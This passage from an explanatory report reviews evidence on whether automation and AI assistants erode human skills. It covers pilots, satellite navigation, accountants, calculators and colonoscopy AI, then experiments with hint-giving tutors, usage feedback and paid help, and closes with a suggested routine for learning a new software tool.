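The Italian ban and the outages largely avoid this problem, because neither the developers nor the support agents chose when to lose their assistant. But nobody tested them while they were without it. A company could test its employees cheaply by setting them a short task without AI before it introduces an assistant, and a similar one every few months afterwards.

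## What earlier automation did to skills, from cockpits to colonoscopy

Chatbots are too new for anyone to have followed developers through ten years of using them, but researchers have tested people who rely on older automation such as autopilots, satellite navigation and calculators. Much of this work goes back to *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a short paper about control rooms in industrial plants.

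Bainbridge argued that automation takes away the practice people need for when it fails. After engineers automate a plant, the operator still has to watch it and take over if something goes wrong. When changing a setting by hand, an experienced operator makes a few well-timed adjustments and the output moves smoothly to its new level, while a beginner overshoots in both directions. Fine control fades without use, so an operator who has spent years watching may be a beginner again. The operator will also have to take over when the plant is behaving oddly and controlling it takes more skill than usual.

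An operator also has to understand the process to work out what has gone wrong, but people recall knowledge less easily when they seldom use it. They develop this kind of knowledge only by acting on it and seeing the result. Bainbridge reported a concern that automated plants were "riding on" the skills of operators who had once run them by hand, and that later operators would never have those skills. Her argument covers both deskilling and failure to form a skill.

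Monitoring a control system is also hard. Engineers install the system because it makes better decisions than the operator, then expect the operator to check those decisions. Bainbridge suggested giving operators some hands-on control in every shift, or practice on a simulator. She thought the most reliable systems might need the most spending on training, because their operators so rarely have to step in.

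The paper draws on studies from its time but does not measure how fast skills fade. *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30* reviews case studies from three fields and concludes that the ironies persist despite faster and more reliable technology. Case studies can show that such problems still occur, but not how common they are or how much skill people lose.

### Airline pilots

Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested the physical and mental sides of flying separately. They had 16 airline pilots fly routine and unusual scenarios in a Boeing 747-400 simulator with varying amounts of automation, graded their performance and asked what they were thinking about. The pilots could still scan the instruments and control the aircraft by hand fairly well, even when they said they seldom practised. They had more trouble with the mental side of hand-flying, such as keeping track of their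 position without a map display, deciding on the next navigational step and recognising a failed instrument.

*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) describes aviation as the best-established template for deskilling and cites this study as support. The study tested only 16 pilots, which is weak evidence for such a broad claim. Casner and colleagues also tested the pilots at only one point in their careers, so they could not measure how much anyone had declined. They found that performance on the mental tasks was related to how often pilots' minds wandered while the automation was on. Mind-wandering may have weakened their skills, or pilots who were less engaged to begin with may have both performed worse and let their minds wander more.

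A larger study found that physical skill suffers too. Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016) had 126 airline pilots fly a landing approach by hand in a simulator. Long-haul pilots strayed further from the correct path than short-haul pilots, and recent practice predicted accuracy better than total flying experience or time since flight school. Both studies can be right, because a pilot may become less precise and still fly acceptably by hand.

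Haslbeck and Hoermann's result is better evidence about lack of practice than about autopilots. A long-haul pilot makes only a few flights a month, so she would get fewer landings than a short-haul pilot even if both always landed by hand. The groups may also have differed in other ways, since nobody assigned pilots to their fleets at random.

### Drivers, accountants and pupils

Dahmani and Bohbot (2020) asked 50 regular drivers how much they had used satellite navigation, then had them navigate virtual environments without it. Drivers with more lifetime use had worse spatial memory. Three years later, they retested 13 of the drivers, and those who had used satellite navigation most in the meantime had declined most.

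Margondai and colleagues cite this decline without mentioning that it comes from 13 people. In a sample that small, a correlation has to reach about 0.55 to be statistically significant, so the study could detect only a strong relationship and would tend to overestimate any it found. People who are already bad at finding their way may also use GPS more. Dahmani and Bohbot tried to rule this out by showing that heavy use did not stem from people feeling they had a poor sense of direction, but people can misjudge that.

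An experiment by Ishikawa and colleagues (2008) is closer to the comparison between chatbots and web search, because it compared a newer aid with an older one. People walked routes using a satellite navigation device, using a paper map, or after someone had shown them the way. Those with the device walked further and stopped more often than those with a map, and drew less accurate sketch maps than those who had been shown the route. The experiment measured what people learned about a new place, not whether they had lost an ability.

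Researchers seldom get to study a workplace that has lost its automation. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues (2018) studied a firm that stopped using software for fixed-asset accounting, which tracks the value of equipment and other long-term assets. The accountants had relied on the software for more than a decade and struggled to do the work without it. In a later paper on skill erosion in accounting, Rinta-Kahila and colleagues (2023) reported that neither workers nor managers had noticed the loss of skill while the automation was running.

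This is a case study, so it gives no effect size and doesn't compare these accountants with others who had always worked by hand. It does show how a loss of skill can stay hidden. As long as the software produces correct accounts, nobody has a reason to test whether the staff could produce them without it. The same would be true of a team whose coding agent resolves every version conflict.

Calculators have been studied much more, and the research found modest gains on average and no general loss of skill. Two meta-analyses, by Hembree and Dessart (1986) and Ellington (2003), covered 79 and 54 classroom studies, according to Margondai and colleagues. Voinea and colleagues add that gains were largest when teachers designed lessons around the calculator, and smaller when pupils used it only for drills or to check answers.

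The one exception was fourth grade, when pupils are about nine or ten. Hembree and Dessart found that sustained calculator use in that grade seemed to hinder average pupils' basic skills. A single result for one grade could be due to chance, but this one is plausible because children of that age are still learning to calculate. Older pupils had mostly learned arithmetic before they got a calculator, and schools went on teaching them mathematics afterwards. The calculator studies are therefore good evidence that a tool need not erode a skill people keep practising, but weaker evidence about what happens when they stop.

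### The "Google effect"

Critics once blamed web search for the harm they now attribute to chatbots. The best-known evidence was Sparrow, Liu and Wegner's *Google effects on memory*. In one experiment, 60 students typed trivia statements into a computer, and those who thought the computer would save the statements recalled fewer than those who thought it would erase them.

The Sparrow paper has a poor replication record, though the failures concern different parts of it. The Social Sciences Replication Project (Camerer and colleagues, 2018) repeated 21 experiments from *Nature* and *Science* with larger samples and reproduced the main result of 13. One of the eight failures was an experiment from the Sparrow paper. In the original experiment, 46 students answered hard trivia questions and were then slower to name the colour of computer-related words, supposedly because they were already thinking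 of looking up the answers. The failure undermines the idea that hard questions make people think of computers, but leaves open whether people remember less when they expect to have access to the information later.

The memory result has held up somewhat better. Schooler and Storm (2021) found that people remembered saved information less well than deleted information if they thought the saving process was reliable. But forgetting trivia that a computer has stored is a small loss, and these experiments did not test whether years of web search weaken memory in general. The "Google effect" became famous through single-session experiments with small samples, and many early findings on chatbots come from similar studies, which is a reason for caution about them.

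Broader evidence on technology and thinking is reassuring but hard to interpret. Margondai and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 57 studies, with more than 400,000 older adults, in which people who used more technology had a lower risk of cognitive impairment. Using technology may help keep people's minds active, but people whose memory is failing may also stop using it. Older people can also lose a specific skill, such as reading a map, while staying in good cognitive health.

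### Colonoscopy before and after AI

Most doctors and nurses in the Wolters Kluwer survey feared that AI would erode skills. But *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of this in only one study, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025).

In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the large bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The usual measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one. Doctors with higher rates prevent more cancers. At the end of 2021, four clinics in Poland introduced an AI image-recognition system that marks suspected growths on the screen.

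Budzyń and colleagues looked at colonoscopies done without AI, comparing those from roughly the three months before the AI system arrived with those from the three months after. They left out the first 100 colonoscopies at each clinic after the AI arrived, to give the doctors time to get used to it. The 19 endoscopists had an average of 27.6 years' experience, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

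| Colonoscopies without AI | Before (795) | After (648) | 95% confidence interval for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one adenoma found | 28.4% | 22.4% | −10.5 to −1.6 points |
| Adenomas per colonoscopy | 0.54 | 0.43 | −0.24 to +0.01 |
| Advanced adenomas per colonoscopy | 0.062 | 0.063 | −0.03 to +0.03 |

The fall of 6 percentage points means the doctors found adenomas in about one fewer patient in every 17. Adjusted for patients' age and sex and differences between doctors, the odds ratio was 0.69 (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.89).

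*Augmentation or erosion?* correctly calls the comparison behind the fall from 28.4% to 22.4% a non-randomised before-and-after comparison. The study is easy to mistake for a randomised one because the clinics were taking part in a randomised trial, but that trial only switched the AI on or off according to the date once the clinics had it.

The trial itself, however, compared days with AI to days without it. In the later period, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of the 734 colonoscopies with AI and 22.4% of those without it. A rough 95% confidence interval for this 3-point difference runs from −1.5 to 7.5 points, so the AI may not have helped.

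The doctors also found fewer adenomas with the AI than they had without it a few months earlier, although the difference was not statistically significant. This is hard to explain if they had lost only their unaided skill, because AI raised detection by an average of 8.1 percentage points in 20 randomised trials that Budzyń and colleagues cite. The doctors may have become less attentive whether or not the AI was on, or the patients may have changed.

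### What else could explain the fall

The later patients were younger, with a median age of 59 compared with 62 before, and doctors find adenomas in fewer younger people (14.8% of patients under 60, against 35.6% of older ones). But age can't explain much of the fall. If the share of patients aged 60 or over had dropped by five percentage points, detection would have fallen by only about one percentage point. The later group also included more men, which should have raised detection because men have more adenomas.

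A change in patients' reasons for having a colonoscopy is harder to rule out. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which allowed the clinics to take more patients from their waiting lists. Those patients may have been less likely to have adenomas than earlier patients. Budzyń and colleagues looked at reasons for referral, but these were unknown for 37% of patients, so no adjustment could fully account for this possible difference.

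In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggests that the doctors may have been tired or short of time, because the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382. But these figures count only diagnostic colonoscopies, and the clinics had stopped doing screening ones, so the doctors were not necessarily busier overall. The figure of 795 may not reflect the clinics' workload either. The four clinics contributed 197, 198, 199 and 201 colonoscopies to it, which looks like a target of 200 records each.

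Another objection is that Budzyń and colleagues had no data on withdrawal times. Doctors inspect the bowel mainly while withdrawing the camera, and those who hurry miss more. If the doctors withdrew it faster in the second period, they could have found fewer adenomas without being any less skilled. But they may have hurried because they had come to rely on the AI, so even withdrawal times might not settle whether AI caused the fall in detection.

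Margondai and colleagues find the secondary outcomes hard to reconcile with genuine skill loss, because neither adenomas per colonoscopy nor advanced adenomas fell significantly. The result for adenomas per colonoscopy is weak evidence against skill loss, since that measure fell by about 20%, about as much as the detection rate, and is noisier. Advanced adenomas did not fall at all, but they are rare, and the confidence interval includes a drop of almost half. The doctors may have missed mainly small growths, or the study may have been too small to detect a fall in the dangerous ones.

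The fall was also uneven. The rate dropped from 37.5% to 22.4% among the five female endoscopists and from 25.2% to 22.4% among the 14 men, whose change could be due to chance. It fell most at the two clinics where it had been highest at the start. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this could be regression to the mean, in which unusually high results tend to be followed by more ordinary ones. The study is therefore weaker evidence of a general effect on doctors than the overall figure suggests.

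Osmani points out that three months is a short time to lose a skill built over decades. The doctors also kept practising, since they did almost half of the later colonoscopies without AI. Bainbridge's argument is about people who stop practising, so it doesn't explain this result well. A change in attention fits better. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who get used to AI may become less motivated and focused without it, and they cite an experiment in which endoscopists moved their eyes less when using AI.

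Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter also titled *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, offer a more favourable interpretation, which they call "skill reallocation". Doctors who trust the AI to spot growths may pay more attention to other tasks, such as exposing the whole surface of the bowel or deciding which growths matter. That is possible, but the colonoscopy study did not measure how well doctors did those tasks, so it provides no evidence that anything improved.

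Budzyń and his co-authors have described their result with varying confidence. Budzyń and Romańczyk told GI & Hepatology News that the fall "points to a genuine change in behavior". In December 2025, they and Mori replied to van de Sande and colleagues and other correspondents. They called their work hypothesis-generating and wrote that the field needs high-quality studies to determine whether the effect is genuine. They agreed that trainees need separate study and that the effect might be larger for flat growths that are harder to see. They did not address patient mix or withdrawal times, both of which the original paper had listed as limitations.

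### Later colonoscopy studies

Two later studies found no loss. In *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025) followed endoscopists at one centre in Japan for three years. Half the rooms had AI, so doctors used it in some colonoscopies and not in others, as in Poland. The analysis covered 4,712 colonoscopies by 53 endoscopists, according to *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026).

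Detection without AI did not decline. Doctors who started with high detection rates continued to improve, and those with low rates showed no significant change. But the study had no group of doctors who never used AI, so a gain from three more years of experience could have hidden a small loss. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial published with the study, notes that the research team included developers of the AI system. The editorial also wrongly says that the fall in Poland was greatest among less experienced endoscopists, when all 19 endoscopists in the Polish study were very experienced.

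*Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter about the Japanese study, points out that doctors found more large adenomas and about twice as many cancers without AI as with it. The letter suggests that AI distracts doctors with trivial growths. But cancers are usually large and hard to overlook, so the patients in the two groups may have differed. That would make the comparison less reliable, though it wouldn't by itself explain why detection without AI held up over time.

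Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, ran a prospective study in Norway, meaning that they planned it before collecting the data. Thirteen endoscopists did 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases, first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. The researchers counted colonoscopies in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more. (A polyp is any growth on the bowel wall, and many are adenomas.)

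| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI | Odds ratio, after against before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% | 0.93 (0.76 to 1.12) |
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% | 1.03 (0.79 to 1.34) |

The less experienced doctors found more polyps with AI, but neither group changed significantly between the first phase and the last. Both confidence intervals exclude a fall as large as the Polish one (odds ratio 0.69).

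The Norwegian study isn't a direct replication, though. Pedersen and colleagues tested doctors after removing the AI, while the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may be temporary, since a habit of relying on the AI might disappear once it is gone. The experienced doctors in Norway also found no more polyps with AI than without it. They may have largely ignored it, in which case it was unlikely to weaken their skills. The less experienced doctors had an average of about 17 months of extra practice between the first phase and the last, which could have hidden a loss of skill.

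Together, these studies make a lasting loss of skill among experienced endoscopists look unlikely, at least over the periods studied. They don't rule out a lapse in attention among doctors who switch between working with and without AI.

Little is known about doctors who learn colonoscopy with AI from the start. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, looked back at six endoscopists and found that those trained with AI later did better when working independently. Six people are too few to separate the effect of the training from differences in talent. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists* pools five randomised trials with 3,158 patients. In those trials, AI helped trainees find more adenomas while they used it, but its effect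 on their later work without AI is unknown.

### What predicts a loss

Recent practice seems to matter more than years of experience. Haslbeck and Hoermann found this for pilots, and it would explain why the accountants struggled after software had done the work for a decade, while pupils who went on learning arithmetic did not lose it. Arthur and colleagues (1998) pooled 53 papers on people who had stopped using a trained skill. After more than a year without use, performance had fallen by an average of 1.4 standard deviations, a very large loss. The studies counted time from the end of training, so veterans may forget more slowly.

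Mental skills seem to fade faster than physical ones. Arthur and colleagues found this across many tasks, and the pilots in the 747 simulator had more trouble with thinking than with steering. Physical skills fade too, since the long-haul pilots had lost some precision. The difference may depend partly on how noticeable the lack of practice is. A pilot knows when she has not landed by hand for a month, but she may not notice that she has stopped keeping track of the aircraft's position in her head.

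Continued practice helps only if people are paying attention. Casner and colleagues concluded that pilots' mental skills may depend on how actively they supervise the automation. Pilots get practice when they work out the next step themselves and then check it against the computer, rather than waiting for the computer to provide it. If the fall in Poland was real, it too may have had more to do with attention than with hours of practice.

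The stage of learning also seems to matter. The one warning sign in the calculator research came from children still learning basic arithmetic. Shen and Tamkin's developers, who learned less about Trio when they had an assistant, were also new to the task. People in the colonoscopy studies who were already skilled mostly stayed so.

### Where the comparison with chatbots holds

These studies suggest that skill at resolving version conflicts would fade, because it is mental and a developer may need it only a few times a year. If an assistant resolves the conflict each time, she gets almost no practice, and because the program runs, neither she nor her manager has any reason to notice the loss. A developer who starts her career with an assistant is like Bainbridge's later generation of operators, who never ran the plant by hand.

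Bainbridge also considered computers that advise people, which are closer to chatbots than automatic control systems are. She wrote that people following advice react more slowly than those who work out the steps themselves, and get no practice in being "intelligent". Coding agents are closer to the automated plant, because developers mainly watch and approve. They may have to judge a long change to code they did not write, much as plant operators had to judge decisions that the computer made better than they could.

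A developer usually has more time than a pilot. If her assistant stops working, she can wait, or relearn some of what she has forgotten by reading the documentation or searching the web. Being able to notice a wrong answer matters much more to her than being able to take over in seconds. Voinea and colleagues point out that a chatbot can answer a well-worded question wrongly, whereas a calculator gives the right result if the inputs are right. Chatbot users therefore need to keep more of the underlying skill than calculator users do.

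A chatbot can also do a whole task, which leaves more skills without practice. The AI in the Polish clinics only marked suspicious spots, and the doctors still had to move the camera, examine the growths and decide what to remove. Unlike an autopilot or a polyp detector, though, a chatbot can answer questions about its work. A developer can ask it why two packages conflict and try to predict the answer before she reads it.

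The biggest difference is what the automation replaces. The studies of pilots and endoscopists are about skills that people once used without the automation. A developer who switches from web search to a chatbot already had help, so she has less unaided practice to lose than a pilot who stops flying by hand. She mostly gives up the work of choosing, comparing and adapting other people's answers. The closest parallel among these cases is the switch from a paper map to satellite navigation, since someone with a map still has to plan the route.

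## Experiments on keeping skills while using an assistant

Studies of earlier automation suggest that people keep a skill if they continue to practise it attentively. An assistant makes that practice easy to skip, and researchers have tried remedies such as withholding answers, showing people how they use the assistant, charging for help and teaching people to ask better questions. Most participants were students or were practising a school subject, so the experiments are better evidence about forming a skill than about experts keeping one.

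### A tutor that gives hints

The largest experiment took place at a Turkish high school in autumn 2023. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned whole classes, with nearly 1,000 students in total, to one of three ways of practising mathematics. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, and the students practised it and then took a closed-book exam. Each exam problem closely resembled a practice problem, and both the practice and the exam counted towards students' grades.

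One group practised with GPT-4 in a chat window much like ChatGPT. A second used a tutor, also based on GPT-4, that was instructed to give hints but never the full solution. Its instructions also included the correct solution to each problem and teachers' notes on common mistakes. The control group had only the textbook and their notes.

In the preprint *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, students using an unrestricted chatbot scored 48% higher than the control group during practice, and those using a guided tutor scored 127% higher. On the exam, the chatbot group scored 17% lower than the control group, and the tutor group scored about the same. These are relative changes, and the underlying scores were low.

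| Practised with | Practice score | Exam score |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook and notes | 28% | 32% |
| Unrestricted chatbot | 42% | 27% |
| Guided tutor | 65% | 32% |

The chatbot group scored 5.4 percentage points lower on the exam than the textbook group, or about 0.2 standard deviations. The 95% confidence interval is about 1 to 10 points, so the loss could be trivial or serious. The estimate for the guided tutor is more precise, and a loss or gain of more than about 3 points is unlikely. Students with the guided tutor therefore learned about as much as those with a textbook, although they did more than twice as well in practice.

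When Bastani and colleagues repeatedly asked the unrestricted chatbot for the answers to the practice problems, it was right only 51% of the time. Its mistakes lowered students' practice scores but had no clear effect on their scores on the matching exam problems. Students most often asked only for the answer, so the researchers think they were copying without learning much, whether the answer was right or wrong. If so, today's more accurate models would raise practice scores but not prevent the loss on the exam.

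Unlike the chatbot, the guided tutor withheld answers and had the teachers' material. The experiment can't fully separate the effects of these two differences, but the chatbot's mistakes had only a weak effect on the exam, which suggests that withholding answers mattered more.

Students who used the unrestricted chatbot did worse on the exam but didn't think they had, and those who used the guided tutor thought they had done better when they hadn't.

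People can learn more from practice with a language model's help than from practice alone. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* (2024) describes an experiment with 274 people. Those who received help written by ChatGPT improved by 17%, compared with 1.85% for those who had no help. The Turkish control group had books and notes, which may be why students with the guided tutor did no better.

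### Feedback on requests for answers

Withholding answers also restricts people who have a good reason to want one. Maier and colleagues tested two alternatives in August 2026, with 704 adults in Britain. Participants practised ten fraction problems and then did six more without help. A control group had no AI. Everyone else had an assistant that gave guidance by default and the full answer only on request.

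After each practice problem, some participants received written feedback that described how they had used the assistant and what that meant for their practice, and suggested something to notice about their own understanding. A chart showed where the work fell on a scale from "All with you" to "Mostly the assistant". The feedback never included advice on how much help to ask for.

Others earned points, which had no cash value, for each correct answer. They got 10 points if they had worked alone or asked only for guidance, 5 if they had asked for an intermediate result, and 1 if they had asked for the complete answer. Another group had both the feedback and the points.

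| Group | Practice problems on which people asked for the answer | Score without help | Difference from the no-AI group |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 65% | – |
| Assistant only | 18% | 62% | −3 points |
| Assistant and feedback | 13% | 67% | +2 points |
| Assistant and points scheme | 15% | 58% | −7 points |
| Assistant, feedback and points scheme | 10% | 64% | −1 point |

Each difference in the last column has a margin of error of 7 or 8 points, so none of the groups with an assistant was clearly better or worse than the group without AI. Feedback only brought people back to roughly the level of those who had practised alone.

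The main results compare the two groups that had feedback with the two that had an assistant but no feedback. Feedback reduced requests for answers (odds ratio 0.47) and improved unassisted scores (odds ratio 1.51). The points scheme had no significant effect on either. Maier and colleagues chose in advance to use one-sided tests. With the more usual two-sided tests, both results for feedback would narrowly miss significance, with p-values of about 0.05 and 0.06. The evidence for feedback is promising but needs to be replicated.

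It is also unclear how the feedback worked. On average, people who received it asked for the answer on about half a problem fewer out of nine, and their scores rose by about 5 percentage points. People who asked for more answers did worse on the test, but even if the requests caused all of that difference, the drop in requests would explain only about half of the improvement. The regular comments may also have made people pay more attention. The researchers had hoped feedback would help people judge their own performance, but they didn't become detectably better at it.

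Feedback seemed to interrupt the habit of asking for complete answers. About 38% of people with feedback alone asked for at least one, much the same as the 39% of those with only the assistant. But after asking for one, people with feedback asked for the next one 56% of the time, compared with 70% for people without it.

In this experiment, having an assistant did not significantly lower scores, perhaps because the assistant gave guidance first. Fewer than 40% of participants with only the assistant ever asked it for a complete answer, whereas 61% of those in the similar fraction experiment by Liu and colleagues said they had mainly asked for answers. Whether an assistant gives guidance or answers by default may therefore matter as much as the feedback, but no single experiment has compared the two defaults.

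### Charging for help

The points scheme made people use the assistant less overall, not just for complete answers. Many people seem to have stopped asking for hints as well, although asking for hints didn't lose them any points.

In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and colleagues, 2026), 124 American graduates had to put six objects in order using five logical rules. They first worked alone, then had 20 minutes in which some could ask for help, and finally worked alone again. Each request revealed the correct place of one object and cost the participant either 1.5 or 2.7 cents of real money.

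People made an average of 6.7 requests at the lower price and 3.3 at the higher one. In the final round, all groups were about equally accurate, but those who had paid the lower price were slower, taking 112 seconds per puzzle, compared with 87 for those who had paid more and 92 for those who had never had help. The differences in speed are statistically significant. The difference in requests is significant by the researchers' threshold, a one-sided p-value below 0.10, but not by the usual standard.

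Putting a price on help may have done more good here than in the fraction experiment because the kind of help was different. Every request for help with a puzzle gave away part of the solution, so people who asked less had to work out more of it themselves. The assistant in the fraction experiment could also explain a method, and people who avoided it missed those explanations.

Wu and colleagues also measured how long people worked on each puzzle before first asking for help. Those who spent a larger share of their time working alone improved more, while the number of requests didn't predict improvement once the researchers accounted for starting ability. This suggests trying first matters more than asking less often. However, the confidence interval for time spent alone barely excludes zero, and people chose when to ask. The helper was also a simple program that was always right and never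 explained anything, so it resembled an answer key more than a chatbot.

### Search and forum posts alongside the chatbot

People can also keep using some of the older ways of looking things up. *Responsible use of generative AI in Chinese vocational education* describes an experiment in which 96 students used ChatGPT, the Bing search engine or both to work on a problem about the rules for returning online purchases, while a camera tracked their eyes. They then had ten minutes to work on a similar problem with the same tools.

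| Average result | ChatGPT | Bing | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes for the two tasks | 24.2 | 29.1 | 26.8 |
| Share of viewing time spent on source information | 12% | 23% | 28% |
| Tried to check a claim against a second source | 25% | 69% | 78% |
| Copied AI output directly | 44% | 0% | 13% |
| Score on the second problem | 77.0 | 81.7 | 87.0 |

Students with both tools did best on the second problem and took less than three minutes longer than those with ChatGPT alone. Those with only ChatGPT had the most trust in what they found, although they checked it least.

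These scores don't measure unassisted skill, because students kept their tools for the second problem. The comparison also favours students who could search, because markers gave credit for the quality of sources and students with only ChatGPT couldn't open other websites. The ChatGPT-only students did their checking by asking ChatGPT for a second source.

The average time reported for Bing, 29.1 minutes with a standard deviation of 4.1, is also doubtful. Nobody could take more than 30 minutes, so these figures would require almost everyone to use the full time and one person to finish extremely early, but the paper reports no severe outliers.

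Every student was told to verify claims. That may be why those with both tools looked at sources so much, whereas the web links that Melumad and Yun added to an AI summary did not restore depth. A developer working alone gets no such instruction, so she may need to make checking a fixed part of the task.

Another approach is to show forum posts inside the chatbot. Wang, Goswami and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Instead of Replacing Online Coding Communities with AI*, built a chatbot called ChatCommunity that answers data-science questions using posts from Kaggle. It displays previews of the posts beside each answer, including their authors, votes and view counts. A user can see that several people solved the problem, and perhaps that they did it in different ways.

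In a study with 28 learners, Wang and colleagues compared ChatCommunity, their chatbot that shows previews of community posts with its answers, against GPT-4o, ordinary browsing on Kaggle, and a version of the chatbot that hid the posts. Learners used the previews to reach the original posts, and rated answers as more reliable with previews than without them. In a second study, 12 people tried several designs and preferred rich previews and summaries of what the community thought.

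This is a sensible response to the narrowing range of approaches and the decline of forums, but the reported benefits are trust, interest in the community and help with the task at hand. They don't include better unassisted skill. Greater trust is useful only if the answers deserve it, and votes on a post don't show that the chatbot has summarised it correctly. Most members of such communities only read, so a chatbot that sends people to old posts may not lead anyone to write new ones.

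### Better questions without clearly better grades

The longest of these studies, also one of the smallest, followed a programming course for 12 weeks. In *LLM Chatbots in High School Programming*, Valle Torre, Specht and Oertel (2025) gave 18 Dutch high-school students a chatbot inside their coding environment. Halfway through the course, the students took an exam without it. Those who had more often asked for solutions rather than explanations had much lower grades (a correlation of −0.85).

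The researchers then discussed the difference between the two kinds of request with the class and reviewed each student's questions with them individually. Requests for solutions made up a significantly smaller share of the questions afterwards. Before the coaching, students typically hit an error, asked the chatbot for a fix and pasted in the code. Later, they more often asked a question after their code had run successfully, perhaps to plan the next step.

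The average grade rose from 7.28 on the midterm to 7.56 on the final exam, but the rise was not statistically significant (p = 0.083). With so few students, the comparison could easily have missed a useful improvement. Even a significant rise would have been hard to attribute to the coaching, because the two exams covered different material and a second class of 19 students, who had no coaching, took no midterm.

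A student whom Valle Torre and colleagues call Sam went from asking mostly for solutions to asking mostly for explanations, but Sam's grade fell from 5.50 to 4.37. The researchers conclude that good questions may not make up for gaps in basic knowledge. Consistent with this, students who asked for more explanations before the midterm did no better on it. Asking for solutions correlated strongly with low grades, probably largely because struggling students need solutions more often. If so, changing what students ask would not address the cause of their low grades.

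### Objections to making people work for the answer

Barring a chatbot from giving answers may hurt the students this is meant to help. Maier and colleagues cite a study of school writing classes in which withholding answers discouraged weaker students and made them more dependent on the system. But the Turkish experiment found little or no evidence that the effects differed between types of student, and *Unlocking potential in underachieving learners* (2026) argues that AI can help disadvantaged students manage their own learning when it is barred from giving answers. Those students used AI as part of a mentoring programme, so the result may not apply to someone using a chatbot alone.

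People can also get round restrictions. Maier and colleagues cite research showing that students do this when they have access to an unrestricted assistant, as nearly everyone now does. In the Turkish classrooms, a teacher and another member of staff made sure that students opened no other websites. The learning modes in ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude have no such supervision, so a student who tires of hints can open a normal chat. Feedback is less prone to this problem because it leaves the answer available, although people can ignore it.

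Most of the tasks resembled schoolwork, such as fractions and logic puzzles, which take a few minutes and have one right answer. Participants were tested without help almost immediately after practice. The experiments don't show whether feedback would still work after months of use, when users may have stopped reading it. None of them tested whether working developers keep their skills.

A worker with a deadline may also be right to accept the assistant's answer. Maier and colleagues accept this for tasks such as drafting an email or filling in a tax return, where the person wants the result and not the practice. The same can be true of a version conflict. Suppose that understanding one takes a developer 25 minutes longer than accepting the assistant's fix, and later saves her 10 minutes each time the assistant gets a similar conflict wrong. If it is wrong one time in ten, she needs to meet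 25 more similar conflicts to recover the time. That takes over eight years if she meets three a year, or about five weeks if she meets one every working day.

These figures are invented, and they leave out mistakes she would notice only if she understood the problem. Still, they suggest that she should put her effort into what she will use often or must be able to check. Her employer may disagree, because it is also harmed if nobody on the team can fix a serious failure.

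### A routine for learning a new tool

The following steps are for someone who has to learn a new library or program and has an assistant available. Nobody has tested them as a set. Experiments support some of them, but most of those experiments didn't involve software.

1. Choose what to learn. Work through the parts you will use every week or need to check, and take the finished answer for the rest. This is inferred from the break-even sum above.

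2. Try for a few minutes before asking, and write down your guess. Giebl tested this with web search and found that people remembered the answers better. For software it is inferred, with some support from the puzzle solvers who improved more when they worked alone for longer.

3. Tell the assistant to give a hint or explain the idea first, and to provide complete code only when you ask for it. Bastani and colleagues tested a stricter version in mathematics, which avoided the loss on the exam. For programming it is inferred, because the developers in Shen and Tamkin's experiment who asked for explanations had chosen to do so.

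4. Check an important answer against the documentation or a forum thread, and ask what the alternatives are. The experiment with ChatGPT and Bing tested the combination of chatbot and search, and found better work while people had both tools. That checking also builds skill is inferred, as is the value of asking for alternatives.

5. At the end of a session, look back through the chat and count how often you took a finished answer. Maier and colleagues tested automatic feedback after every problem, with encouraging but uncertain results. Doing the review yourself, and less often, is inferred.

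6. A few days later, redo a small part of the work with the assistant closed. Experiments on memory and practice have tested the benefits of spacing and self-testing, which Bjork and Bjork describe. Their benefit for developers who use assistants is inferred. If you get stuck, go back to the second step with that part.
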